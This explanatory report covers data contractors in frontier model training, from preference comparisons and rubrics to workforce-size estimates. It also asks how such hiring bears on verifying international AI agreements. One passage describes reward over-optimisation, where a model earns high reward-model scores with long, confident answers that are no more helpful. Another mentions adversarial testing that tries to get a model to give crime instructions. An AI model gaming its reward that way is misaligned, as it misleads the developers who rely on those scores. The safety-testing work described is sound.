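# Human feedback and data annotation contractors in frontier model training

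## What do data contractors do in training a model?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies pay data contractors, by the hour or by the task, to produce and check the material that shapes a model's behavior. Contractors write questions and ideal answers, pick the better of two responses, draw up grading criteria and look for requests that make a model fail. Few of them deal with the AI developer directly. A vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor recruits them, manages their work and sells the results. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day. If building an advanced model takes thousands of outside workers, a government that has promised not to build one may find the work hard to hide.

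### Pretraining and post-training

Training a large language model begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a vast collection of documents, mostly from the web, through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next word more accurately. Nobody has to label the documents, because the correct answer is the word that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but only continues whatever text a user types. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model from Meta's Llama family was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu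 3, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Most contractor work belongs to post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. Post-training can raise performance a good deal with little change to pretraining. When the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, revised the post-training of a small model called OLMoE, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Post-training has also used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 147,000 GPU hours (an hour of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. The share has grown since then, and Lambert reports that a single post-training experiment can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU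 hours as of 2026.

### Writing answers and comparing them

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. A contractor writes or receives a prompt, then writes the answer a good assistant would give. The developer trains the model to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but scores it only on the words of the answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 such examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024, most of them generated by other models. Human effort has since shifted toward writing prompts and working on problems at the edge of what models can do. Some of it goes into reasoning traces, a newer product. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 contractors for a feature in The Verge, including some who had to write out every step behind an ideal answer as though a chatbot were thinking aloud.

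Preference comparisons are useful because people can often recognize a better answer more easily than they can write one or define what makes it better. The contractor sees a prompt and two answers, typically from the model in training, and marks which is preferable. The scale often has five points, from a strong preference for A through a tie to a strong preference for B. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties, but the company reduced each mark to A or B before training on it. Even when both answers are wrong, the comparison carries information if one is less wrong or clearer. According to Lambert, one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten.

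Contractors cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer builds a substitute for them. This is the reward model, normally a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r, for any answer to a given prompt. The developer trains it to predict contractors' choices under an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

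Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a contractor would choose A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 percent.

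Training compares the prediction with the contractor's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer. If the contractor picked A in the example, the penalty is 0.31 and the parameters shift slightly. If the contractor picked B, which the reward model gave only a 27 percent chance, the penalty is 1.31 and the parameters shift more, raising B's score and lowering A's. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

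The language model then generates answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make the words in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. This cycle repeats many times. The whole procedure, from comparing answers to adjusting parameters, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

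A well-known weakness of RLHF is that the reward model only approximates what people want. If the developer trains the model too hard to raise its reward score, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls, often because long, confident answers score well without being more helpful. Developers therefore penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point. They can also go back to contractors for fresh comparisons as the model changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this online RLHF, in contrast to training on one fixed dataset. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Developers therefore need people repeatedly over the life of a model. Newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, don't use a separate reward model but still train on human preference data, as Coyne (2026) points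 out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

### Rubrics, simulated offices and attempts to break the model

Preference training produced chatbots that sounded good but were often unreliable. Dzieza describes software as the exception because a computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can improve by trial and error. Answers in law, advertising and financial analysis can't be checked this way, so AI companies paid professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers that have no single correct form.

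Lambert reprints a rubric with ten criteria for judging a model's suggestions of five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. Others are principles about clear organization and engaging language. Another design, for science questions, assigns points to each criterion, up to 5 for an essential fact and minus 1 or minus 2 for a common mistake. An answer that states two essential facts worth 5 points each, omits an optional example worth 2 and makes a one-point mistake would earn 9 of a possible 12. A second model usually grades the answers, and the total serves as the reward in training. Models can also draft rubrics, but vendors still hire many people to write them.

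To train a model as an agent, which works through many steps with software tools, developers need a training environment, a simulated workplace in which the model can attempt whole tasks. The model opens files, runs programs, reads the results and acts again, often receiving a single score at the end. Contractors create the contents of these workplaces, which Mercor calls world-building. According to Dzieza, a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers receives email accounts, calendars and a chat application, and role-plays a real team in its profession. It produces a hundred or more documents for an invented project, such as a mining company's possible move into data centers. One contractor described spending several 16-hour days on this. A different team then takes over the slide decks, meeting notes and forecasts, sets tasks that a model operating in the simulated company fails, and writes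 ideal answers and grading rubrics for them. Workers can only guess how many others share their project, but references to teams such as Management Consulting World No. 133 suggest hundreds or even thousands.

Contractors do adversarial testing by searching for requests that the model gets wrong, which they call stumpers. Finding them takes ingenuity because a model's failures can be hard to predict. For example, a model that passes advanced physics exams may still recommend changing between train lines that do not connect. Adversarial testing for safety is similar, but the contractor tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids, such as giving instructions for a crime. The developer can then target both kinds of failure in the next round of training.

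The remaining type of work is evaluation, which measures a model without necessarily changing it. One contractor graded chatbot conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. The conversations seemed to be with real users, many of them apparently practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces a Mercor recruiting email that offers generalists a mix of writing prompts, writing reference answers and grading a model's reasoning. Developers can use such grades to compare models or to train the next one, and a contractor may be unable to tell which.

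### One task from prompt to delivery

Dzieza follows a content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who answered a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles advertising copywriting at $45 an hour and upward. The link led to Mercor, where Katya answered questions on camera about the résumé from an AI interviewer named Melvin. Some weeks later Katya received an offer, which required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on Katya's own computer.

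Katya worked in a Slack channel with hundreds of other contractors. For each task, she wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, the ideal response, and a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. This took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. On a later, nearly identical project, she also had to show that the model failed on the prompt. She had the same amount of time for each task and earned $8 an hour less.

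Review can involve several layers, with some contractors grading rubrics and others applying them to a chatbot's answers. In a first-person account on Longreads, a contractor describes queuing on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk a task through with a reviewer. Review is partly meant to catch cheating. Vendors sell human expertise and forbid contractors to use AI, but one retail specialist, whose time limit for each task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half, admitted to asking chatbots for prompts that would stump them.

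After review, the vendor delivers the data in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, worth about $500,000 at the small end, as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The developer throws out more of the early batches than the later ones while both sides work out what they want, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A developer that changes its plans midway has little use for the remaining work, which may help explain why Katya's first project stopped without warning after two days and why Mercor cancelled it a few days later.

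### The supply chain

Katya was the last in a chain of at least four parties. The developer's researchers decide what data they need and agree on instructions with the vendor, often in long documents full of priorities and borderline cases. The vendor's own staff turn these instructions into projects, answer questions and check quality. A recruiter or subcontractor may sit between the vendor and the contractor, as Crossing Hurdles did. The roles overlap. Nieman Lab reports that a recruiter for the data company Outlier reached a journalism graduate through Handshake, a job-search platform that universities offer to their students. Handshake has since started its own program to place job seekers in AI training work.

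Contractors at the bottom of the chain get little information about the developer. Katya's managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and code names for projects are standard. But some of the developer's thinking has to reach the contractors. In one of the roles Coyne distinguishes, they extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to consider, which they can do only if somebody tells them what the developer wants. The instructions are therefore a record of the developer's aims, held by people outside the company.

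Developers publish little about this work. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation for six families of models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents usually explained what form the preference judgments took, but gave limited detail on how the companies selected and trained the people making them. Recent documents disclosed less than early ones. Much of what outsiders know about the lower levels of the contracting chain comes from journalists and from contractors willing to talk, and these sources may overrepresent people with grievances.

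The workers who produce training data have changed since InstructGPT. The first chatbots relied on thousands of people, working through companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote sample replies and graded responses in bulk. Dzieza dates the shift to professionals to around the beginning of 2025, when developers began to worry that this kind of grading had stopped improving models. Pay rose with qualifications. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialists, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions $150 or more, and Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earning hundreds of dollars. OpenAI was reportedly working with former investment bankers and Juilliard music students, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025).

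Contractors still do cheaper bulk work. In 2025 about 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor, at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project that November and invited them to do the same work on a renamed project for $16 an hour.

### The verification problem

An international agreement on AI might cap the size of training runs, require tests before a powerful model is widely used, or ban certain research, such as work on AI systems that design their own successors. Each party would want a verifier, either a state or an international body, to check that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides the verifier's job into confirming that declared projects are what their owners claim and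 that there are no undeclared ones. A covert program is AI development that one party hides from the others, either by using a secret data center or by giving a false account of what a known one is doing. A research ban would be harder to check by monitoring chips, since some experiments need few of them.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year, while much of the hardware for monitoring chips does not exist yet. It is uncertain how well they would work. The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a prohibited AI program needs and how loyal they are. If each of 50 people had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance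 of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 5 percent; with 1,000 people it would be 63 percent. This calculation covers only people who know enough to recognize a violation. Lambert puts the technical team behind a model at tens to hundreds of people, whom a determined government could vet and watch. Contractors on a single project can outnumber that team many times, but a person who has spent a week writing rubrics for an unnamed client may have nothing to report.

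## How many people work in the industry?

Several hundred thousand people probably earn something from this work each year, but their combined hours would fill only tens of thousands of full-time jobs. Published figures run from about a hundred to 30 million because companies and journalists count different things. The largest figures count registrations, which include everyone who has opened an account with a vendor, even those who have never done a task. Active contractors are the people who work in a given week, usually a small fraction of those registered. Full-time equivalents measure total hours worked, so at 2,000 hours a year, four contractors who each work 10 hours a week make up about one full-time job. The vendors described below each have between about a hundred and a little over a thousand staff of their own.

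### Registered and active contractors

Mercor has more than 150 registered experts for each active contractor. About 30,000 professionals work on the platform in a given week, according to a Mercor statement in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), by Foody, who runs Mercor, puts the company's network at more than five million experts and describes them as "getting paid to train frontier AI models." They can't all be earning at once, because the $4 million a day that Mercor reports paying out would come to 80 cents each.

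Estimates of the number of contractors at Surge AI differ by a factor of about 20. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) reports the founder's count of more than a million, while Sacra, an investment-research firm, gives about 50,000. Surge's revenue was $1.2 billion in 2024. If it paid two-thirds of that to contractors, roughly the share that Sacra estimates for Mercor, a million people would have earned an average of $800 each over the year, and 50,000 would have earned $16,000. The smaller figure looks closer to the number of people who regularly work for Surge, as the larger one probably includes many who have done a few tasks or none.

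Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had at least 240,000 contractors. *$1B ARR, Zero VC Funding, No Sales Team, 110 Employees*, a newsletter article about Surge, puts Scale's annual revenue at the time at around $870 million, or about $3,600 per contractor before Scale took its share. For full-time work, that would be less than $2 an hour. Most of the 240,000 must therefore have worked only occasionally, even allowing for low pay in poorer countries.

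The size of Handshake's network is even less useful as a guide to how many people do AI work, because most of its members joined to look for ordinary jobs. Handshake counts 20 million knowledge workers in a job advertisement, while 虎嗅网's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026) gives a figure of 30 million users.

| Vendor | Figure | Type of count | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
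| Scale AI | 240,000 or more | Contractors, probably including inactive ones | June 2025 | Business Insider |
| Scale AI | Over 1,000 | Vendor staff | 2025 | *$1B ARR, Zero VC Funding, No Sales Team, 110 Employees* |
| Surge AI | Over 1 million | Contractors, by the founder's count | September 2025 | Nguyen |
| Surge AI | About 50,000 | Contractors, outside estimate | 2025 | Sacra |
| Surge AI | About 130 | Vendor staff | 2025 | Sacra |
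| Mercor | Over 5 million | Registered | November 2026 | Foody |
| Mercor | Over 100,000 | Hired at any time | Undated | Sacra |
| Mercor | About 30,000 | Active in a week | October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Mercor | Over 400 | Vendor staff | 2026 | Mercor |
| Handshake | 20 to 30 million | Registered, mostly for other work | 2026 | Handshake; 虎嗅网 |

Vendors have few staff compared with the number of contractors they manage. Mercor has about one employee for every 75 active contractors, and Surge, by Sacra's figures, has one for nearly 400. Handshake advertised for a project lead to coordinate "hundreds to thousands" of contractors on programs lasting several weeks to several months, while working directly with the AI developer. Anyone trying to identify the client would learn more from these staff than from the contractors.

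### The Oxford Economics study

The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study that Scale AI paid the consultancy Oxford Economics to carry out. The study concluded that the industry provided "earning opportunities" for about 200,000 people in the country in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs.

Oxford Economics began with the industry's revenue. Market-research reports gave an average of $15.1 billion worldwide for 2024. The published revenues of individual companies added up to $8.2 billion, which is probably too low, since some large companies don't report this business separately. The market reports attributed about a third of revenue to the United States, so Oxford Economics put the American market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion. It combined this with Scale's own data to estimate how many people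 the industry paid. It adjusted the total to avoid counting contractors more than once, since many work for several vendors, but does not say how large the adjustment was.

Both inputs are uncertain. Market researchers disagree widely about the industry's size. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) quotes an estimate of $3.77 billion for the worldwide data collection and labeling market in 2024, less than half of Oxford Economics' lower figure. Scale AI may also be unrepresentative of the industry. Its revenue per contractor was about $3,600, compared with $24,000 at Surge by Sacra's count, though part of that gap comes from counting different kinds of contractor. Oxford Economics also included people who label images for self-driving cars and medical software, so the 200,000 estimate covers the whole annotation industry, and fewer people worked on frontier models.

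Scale had an interest in the study's result. Combs notes in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says* that the company had reportedly settled lawsuits accusing it of underpaying and misclassifying its workers, and that vendors stood to gain from a possible federal rule making it easier to use contract labor. Finding a large workforce that values flexibility strengthens the case for such a rule. Scale's interest is a reason to be careful with the study, particularly its findings on why people do the work, but it does not mean the headcount is wrong.

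The same Oxford Economics study put the industry's direct contribution to the American economy at $2.1 billion, which covers contractors' earnings, staff wages, profits and some taxes. If the 200,000 contractors had received all of it, they would have averaged $10,500 each. At $25 an hour, that would pay for 420 hours of work per person, or 42,000 full-time equivalents in total, and at $15 an hour it would pay for 70,000 full-time equivalents. Both totals are upper limits for those wages, because contractors received only part of the $2.1 billion.

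In October 2025, Oxford Economics emailed a survey to a random selection of American contractors on Outlier, Scale's platform, and analyzed 914 responses. About 30 percent usually worked less than 10 hours a week, and more than half worked less than 20. Only 9 percent worked 40 hours or more. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 20 hours a week. Frequent workers may have been more likely to answer, and Oxford Economics asked respondents to include time spent on onboarding and research.

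Contractors in lower-paid parts of the industry may depend on it more. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 American data workers, found a median of 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, which would come to $22,620 over a full year. The union and its research partner, TechEquity, included people who rate search results, so not all respondents were training chatbots.

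### An estimate from Mercor's payroll

Dividing a vendor's total pay to contractors by the average hourly rate gives the number of hours it pays for, without relying on the vendor's count of its workers. Mercor pays its contractors $4 million a day, or $133 for each of the 30,000 who are active. Data Phoenix reported an average rate of $85 an hour in late 2025. At that rate, Mercor pays for about 47,000 hours a day, or 1.6 hours per active contractor. Over 365 days, that is 17.2 million hours, or about 8,600 full-time equivalents at 2,000 hours a year.

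| Average hourly rate | Hours bought per day | Hours per person per day | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 80,000 | 2.7 | 14,600 |
| $85 | 47,100 | 1.6 | 8,600 |
| $95 | 42,100 | 1.4 | 7,700 |
| $100 | 40,000 | 1.3 | 7,300 |

Mercor now advertises an average of more than $95 an hour, which would put the total below 7,700. The true average may be lower, because Mercor does not explain whether it averages over people, projects or hours. If it averages over projects, a few large, low-paid ones would add many hours but barely lower the average. The Instagram tagging project, which paid $21 an hour or less, was one such project. Current advertisements are consistent with a range of $50 to $100. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covered 3,988 open jobs with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. Among those open to US residents, the median was $90 for mathematics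 and science and also $90 for adversarial testing, although Mercor's own median for adversarial testing was $50.

Mercor's reported revenue is roughly consistent with its payroll figure. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion in June 2026 and that about two-thirds of revenue went to contractors. That implies contractor pay of about $3.7 million a day, close to the $4 million Mercor gives.

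The figure of 30,000 people is harder to accept. Data Phoenix used it in late 2025, when Mercor was paying out $1.5 million a day, or about $50 per contractor. Mercor's payroll has since grown to $4 million a day, but the published headcount hasn't changed. Either the average contractor is working far more than a year ago, or the headcount is out of date. At $50 a day each, $4 million would pay 80,000 people. The estimate of full-time equivalents would stay the same, because it depends only on total pay and the hourly rate.

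The same method gives rough estimates for other vendors. According to 虎嗅网, Handshake pays experts 60 to 70 percent of its roughly $1 billion in annual revenue from AI training. At $85 an hour, that would fund 3,500 to 4,100 full-time equivalents. If Surge paid out two-thirds of its 2024 revenue at the same rate, it would fund about 4,700. Together with Mercor, the three companies would have roughly 17,000 full-time equivalents, or about 29,000 if the average rate were $50 an hour. Scale and the many smaller vendors would add to this total, especially those hiring in low-wage countries, where each dollar buys more hours.

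### Spending by developers and growth through 2026

Each major AI developer was spending about $1 billion a year on human-generated data in 2025, according to a TIME investigation that Lu summarizes. The vendors' accounts suggest this is plausible for a few of the largest buyers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent, or $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

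Handshake grew even faster. In April 2026 The Information put Handshake's annualized gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and between $5 million and $10 million a year earlier. Annualized revenue usually means the latest month multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what customers paid over the past year. Gross revenue also includes the money paid to contractors. After paying them, Handshake would keep about $300 million of its $1 billion.

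Adding Mercor's annual revenue rate in June, Handshake's in April and Surge's 2024 revenue gives a little over $4 billion. The total mixes dates and may count some money twice, because vendors also supply one another. Handshake entered the business after data-labeling companies hired it to find workers, according to Upstarts Media's *Handshake's CEO Declares 'Refounding' Of His $3.5B Startup, All Around AI*. In that arrangement, a developer's payment could appear in the revenue of both the labeling company and the recruiter.

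Demand was still growing in the second half of 2026, at least at Mercor. The company expected annualized revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, and in November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double the year before. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking Chinese model developers as customers. At Handshake, growth may have slowed. At the end of August, its chief executive, Garrett Lord, put AI revenue at about $1 billion, with $2 billion expected. The $1 billion is hardly more than the April figure, though Lord may have been describing revenue already received.

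Individual contractors can run out of work even while the industry grows. Two-thirds of the workers in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. Work also moves between vendors. AI developers reportedly stopped working with Scale after Meta's investment, which helped Mercor, and Meta later paused its own work with Mercor after a security breach. Contractors whose platform lost a client would see tasks disappear even if developers were buying just as much data elsewhere. Developers have also shifted spending toward specialists, which leaves less for generalists such as Katya. Reports that work is disappearing are therefore weak evidence about total demand, though they are good evidence about particular projects and skills.

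### Location and turnover

Upstarts Media describes the older labeling companies as similar to outsourcing firms. They hired large numbers of people in developing countries to give cheap feedback, and did not require higher education. The demand for professionals has brought more of the work to rich countries, but the low-wage market still exists. AITraining.jobs found that Surge advertised a median of $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while another vendor, Welo Data, offered $12, partly because the two hire in different countries.

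None of the vendors' headcounts in the table above is broken down by country. If contractors were distributed across countries in proportion to revenue, Oxford Economics' figure of 200,000 Americans would imply about 600,000 people worldwide. Lower pay abroad would raise that number, since the same revenue could support more workers there. Like the American figure, the worldwide number would include people who label data for cars and medical devices.

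Many contractors have another occupation. In the Oxford Economics survey, 23 percent held a full-time job elsewhere, and nearly a third of those with other work were in senior management or leadership positions. Bianet also describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They may do data work only until they find something better.

Turnover is correspondingly high. According to Sacra, Mercor has hired more than 100,000 people to date and has more than 30,000 active in a week, which implies that around 70,000 were not working that week. Some were between projects and others had left for good. The Oxford Economics figures also suggest short spells of work, since someone working 20 hours a week would reach the 420 hours calculated above in 21 weeks. Former contractors may remember the instructions they followed and the answers they graded,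 so a verifier could look for witnesses among several times as many people as work in any one week. Their memories become less useful as developers replace the models they worked on.

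## How many people does one model need?

A million preference comparisons and 20,000 expert tasks would take fewer than 100 people working full-time for a year. Large developers buy perhaps forty times that much work and spread it over thousands of contractors. The developers rarely publish the numbers, and Chalkidis concluded that their recent silence about human feedback "raises serious questions about labor obfuscation." Most headcounts for a single project therefore come from contractors, leaked memos and author lists.

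Spending gives a rough estimate of how many contractors work for a whole company. Lu reported that each major developer was spending about $1 billion a year on human-generated data in 2025. If two-thirds of that went to contractors at an average of $85 an hour, it paid for 7.8 million hours, or about 3,900 full-time jobs. If each person worked 20 hours a week for 50 weeks, those hours would require nearly 8,000 people. These estimates cover every model and product the company worked on that year, including unreleased experiments.

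A single contract can be much smaller. Lambert's example of a modest order for preference data costs $500,000 and runs for six weeks. If two-thirds of that money went to contractors at $50 an hour, it would pay for about 6,700 hours, enough for 55 people working 20 hours a week for the six weeks.

### Documented projects

The largest vendor project with a published headcount is Musen, the code name for the Instagram tagging work that Meta bought from Mercor. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak in 2025, according to two people on the project cited in Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. The project ended on November 11, when Mercor blamed "project scope changes," according to Ngo (2025), *World's youngest self-made billionaires face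 backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Neither article connects Musen to a particular model, and tagging videos is simpler than most of the work that goes into a chatbot or agent. Musen is therefore only weak evidence that a frontier model needs thousands of contractors, though it is good evidence that one developer can put that many on a single project.

Other projects at Mercor seem to have involved hundreds of people. Katya's first project had several hundred contractors. One of Mercor's simulated-office teams was called Management Consulting World No. 133. If Mercor numbered these teams in order and each had five members, the consulting teams alone had at least 665 people.

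DeepSeek, which until recently named its annotators, is at the other extreme. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 27 people under "Data Annotation," alongside about 210 in research and engineering and 24 in business and compliance. The report doesn't say whether the 27 labeled data themselves, supervised outside workers, or both, so 27 is best read as a minimum. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a Google paper on a test for research agents, thanks "expert data annotators" without naming or counting them.

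DeepSeek has since dropped the heading. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) thanks one tester by name along with "other testers," and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, has no annotation group either. But the newer report's business and compliance list has grown to more than 120 names. Three of them match names from the old annotation list, and several others belong to people DeepSeek used to list as researchers and engineers. The company may have rearranged its credits. It may also need less manual work, since it now relies on large automated pipelines to create training tasks.

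Meta has also tried using its own employees. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes a unit of 6,500 people where Meta had elite engineers label data. Employees said they could join or quit, according to The Free Press Journal. Six weeks after the transfers, Meta gave way and promised to "defer to each individual's choice," in a memo quoted in The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). It is unclear how many of the 6,500 labeled data, or for how much of their time. If all of them had done so full time, they would have supplied 13 million hours a year, well above the 7.8 million that $1 billion might buy from contractors.

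Some employees contribute data without doing any extra tasks, so a headcount of annotators would leave them out. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software that Meta has installed on its US staff's computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The recordings are meant to teach agents how people use computers.

### From tasks to people

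The number of people a project needs depends on the amount of work and the time each person can give to it:

people = tasks × hours per task ÷ hours per person

If each preference comparison takes five minutes, one million of them take about 83,000 hours. A team of 42 people working 2,000 hours each could finish in a year. To finish in four weeks, at 160 hours per person, the developer would need about 520 people.

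Expert work involves fewer tasks, but each takes much longer. If a task takes five hours to write, including the ideal answer and rubric, 20,000 tasks take 100,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for 50 people.

Both cases are illustrations, and the results are sensitive to the time per task:

| Work | Time per task | Total hours | Full-time people for a year | Full-time people for four weeks |
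|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million comparisons | 5 minutes | 83,000 | 42 | 520 |
| 1 million comparisons | 30 minutes | 500,000 | 250 | 3,125 |
| 20,000 expert tasks | 3.5 hours | 70,000 | 35 | 440 |
| 20,000 expert tasks | 5 hours | 100,000 | 50 | 625 |
| 20,000 expert tasks | 8 hours | 160,000 | 80 | 1,000 |

Comparing two short answers could plausibly take five minutes. At that pace, Lambert's price of $1 to $10 per comparison would be $12 to $120 an hour, including the vendor's share. Comparing two long reports, or two attempts at a task in a simulated office, could easily take half an hour or more.

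The times for expert tasks are the shrinking limits set for the retail specialist in Dzieza's feature. The five-hour limit comes from the Chinese version on 凤凰网. Official limits may understate how long the work takes. Another contractor, a television writer called Chris, turned off the monitoring software while reading instructions and kept working unpaid after the time ran out. A vendor's records would not include those hours, so a developer that used the records to plan its own workforce would hire too few people.

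Older models needed less labor. InstructGPT used about 13,000 example answers, plus comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. At 15 minutes per example answer and 10 minutes for each prompt's comparisons, that work would take 8,750 hours, or between four and five people for a year or 55 for four weeks. DeepSeek's 27 annotators could supply 54,000 hours a year if they all labeled full time, enough for about 650,000 five-minute comparisons or nearly 11,000 five-hour expert tasks.

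Evaluation can need even fewer people. *DeepSeek-V4* reports more than 7,800 head-to-head comparisons on writing and search between the new model and either Google's Gemini or other DeepSeek systems. If people made all these judgments and each took ten minutes, eight people could have finished in about four weeks.

The two illustrative cases add up to 92 full-time people for a year, while $1 billion of spending implies about 3,900. Part of the gap must come from the number of models and products a large company develops at once. The rest could be because a frontier model uses far more than a million comparisons and 20,000 expert tasks. There isn't enough public information to tell how much each explanation contributes, so 92 is not a reliable estimate of how many people it takes to match the best current models.

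### Why developers use thousands of people

Speed has the largest effect on headcount. Developers need comparisons of the current model's answers before they train the next version. Doing a year's work in four weeks takes 12.5 times as many people. Work also arrives unevenly. On Katya's second project, managers would announce that new tasks were coming in half an hour, and contractors dropped whatever they were doing to claim as many as they could before a progress bar reached zero. A vendor that promises fast delivery has to keep many more people available than the total hours would require.

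Most contractors also work part time. At 20 hours a week, roughly the average in the Oxford Economics survey, the four-week example would need about 1,040 people instead of 520.

Vendors can influence these hours. The replacement for Musen paid less, but the offer included "higher hour caps," Wilkins reports in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*. If the average worker went from 20 hours a week to 30, Mercor could get the same amount of tagging from a third fewer people.

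People often disagree about which answer is better, so a developer may collect several ratings of each pair to reduce the effect of individual taste and careless mistakes. With one rating per pair, 42 people working full time could compare a million pairs in a year. With three ratings per pair, the same million pairs require three million judgments and 250,000 hours. To finish in four weeks, the developer would need about 3,100 people working half time.

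Languages and professions also increase the headcount, because people can't do tasks outside their knowledge. Hiring more Spanish speakers, for example, would not solve a shortage of Finnish speakers. If the million comparisons were split evenly among 40 languages, each language would need about one full-time worker for a year, or 13 for four weeks.

凤凰网 lists vacancies for a wide range of professions, including chefs, archivists, private detectives, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, as well as an expert on the humor of young North American teenagers. Suppose a developer divides its 20,000 expert tasks equally among 100 professions. Each profession gets 200 tasks, or 1,000 hours, which is half a year's work for one person. If the developer wants ten people from each profession, so that the model does not learn the habits of a single lawyer or chef, it must hire 1,000 people for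 100 hours each.

Developers also run several kinds of project at once. One contractor recorded himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while he rattled pots and pans. Another listened to conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked when each person started and stopped talking, to the millisecond. Others described video clips or checked whether an image matched its prompt. Ten such projects with 500 people each would have 5,000 places, but fewer than 5,000 people if some contractors worked on more than one.

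Turnover, by contrast, makes any count taken at a single moment lower than the total number of people who took part. If the 3,100 half-time workers in the example stayed for an average of two of the four weeks and were replaced when they left, about 6,200 people would have taken part. A peak figure like Musen's leaves out everyone who had already left or had not yet joined.

### What a program without products would still need

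A covert program that had nothing to sell could avoid much of this hiring. It would have no reason to cover 40 languages or teenage humor, and it could skip natural-sounding voices, image generation and Instagram tags. If it could wait a year for the three million judgments in the earlier example, it could use 125 full-time employees instead of 3,100 part-time contractors working for four weeks.

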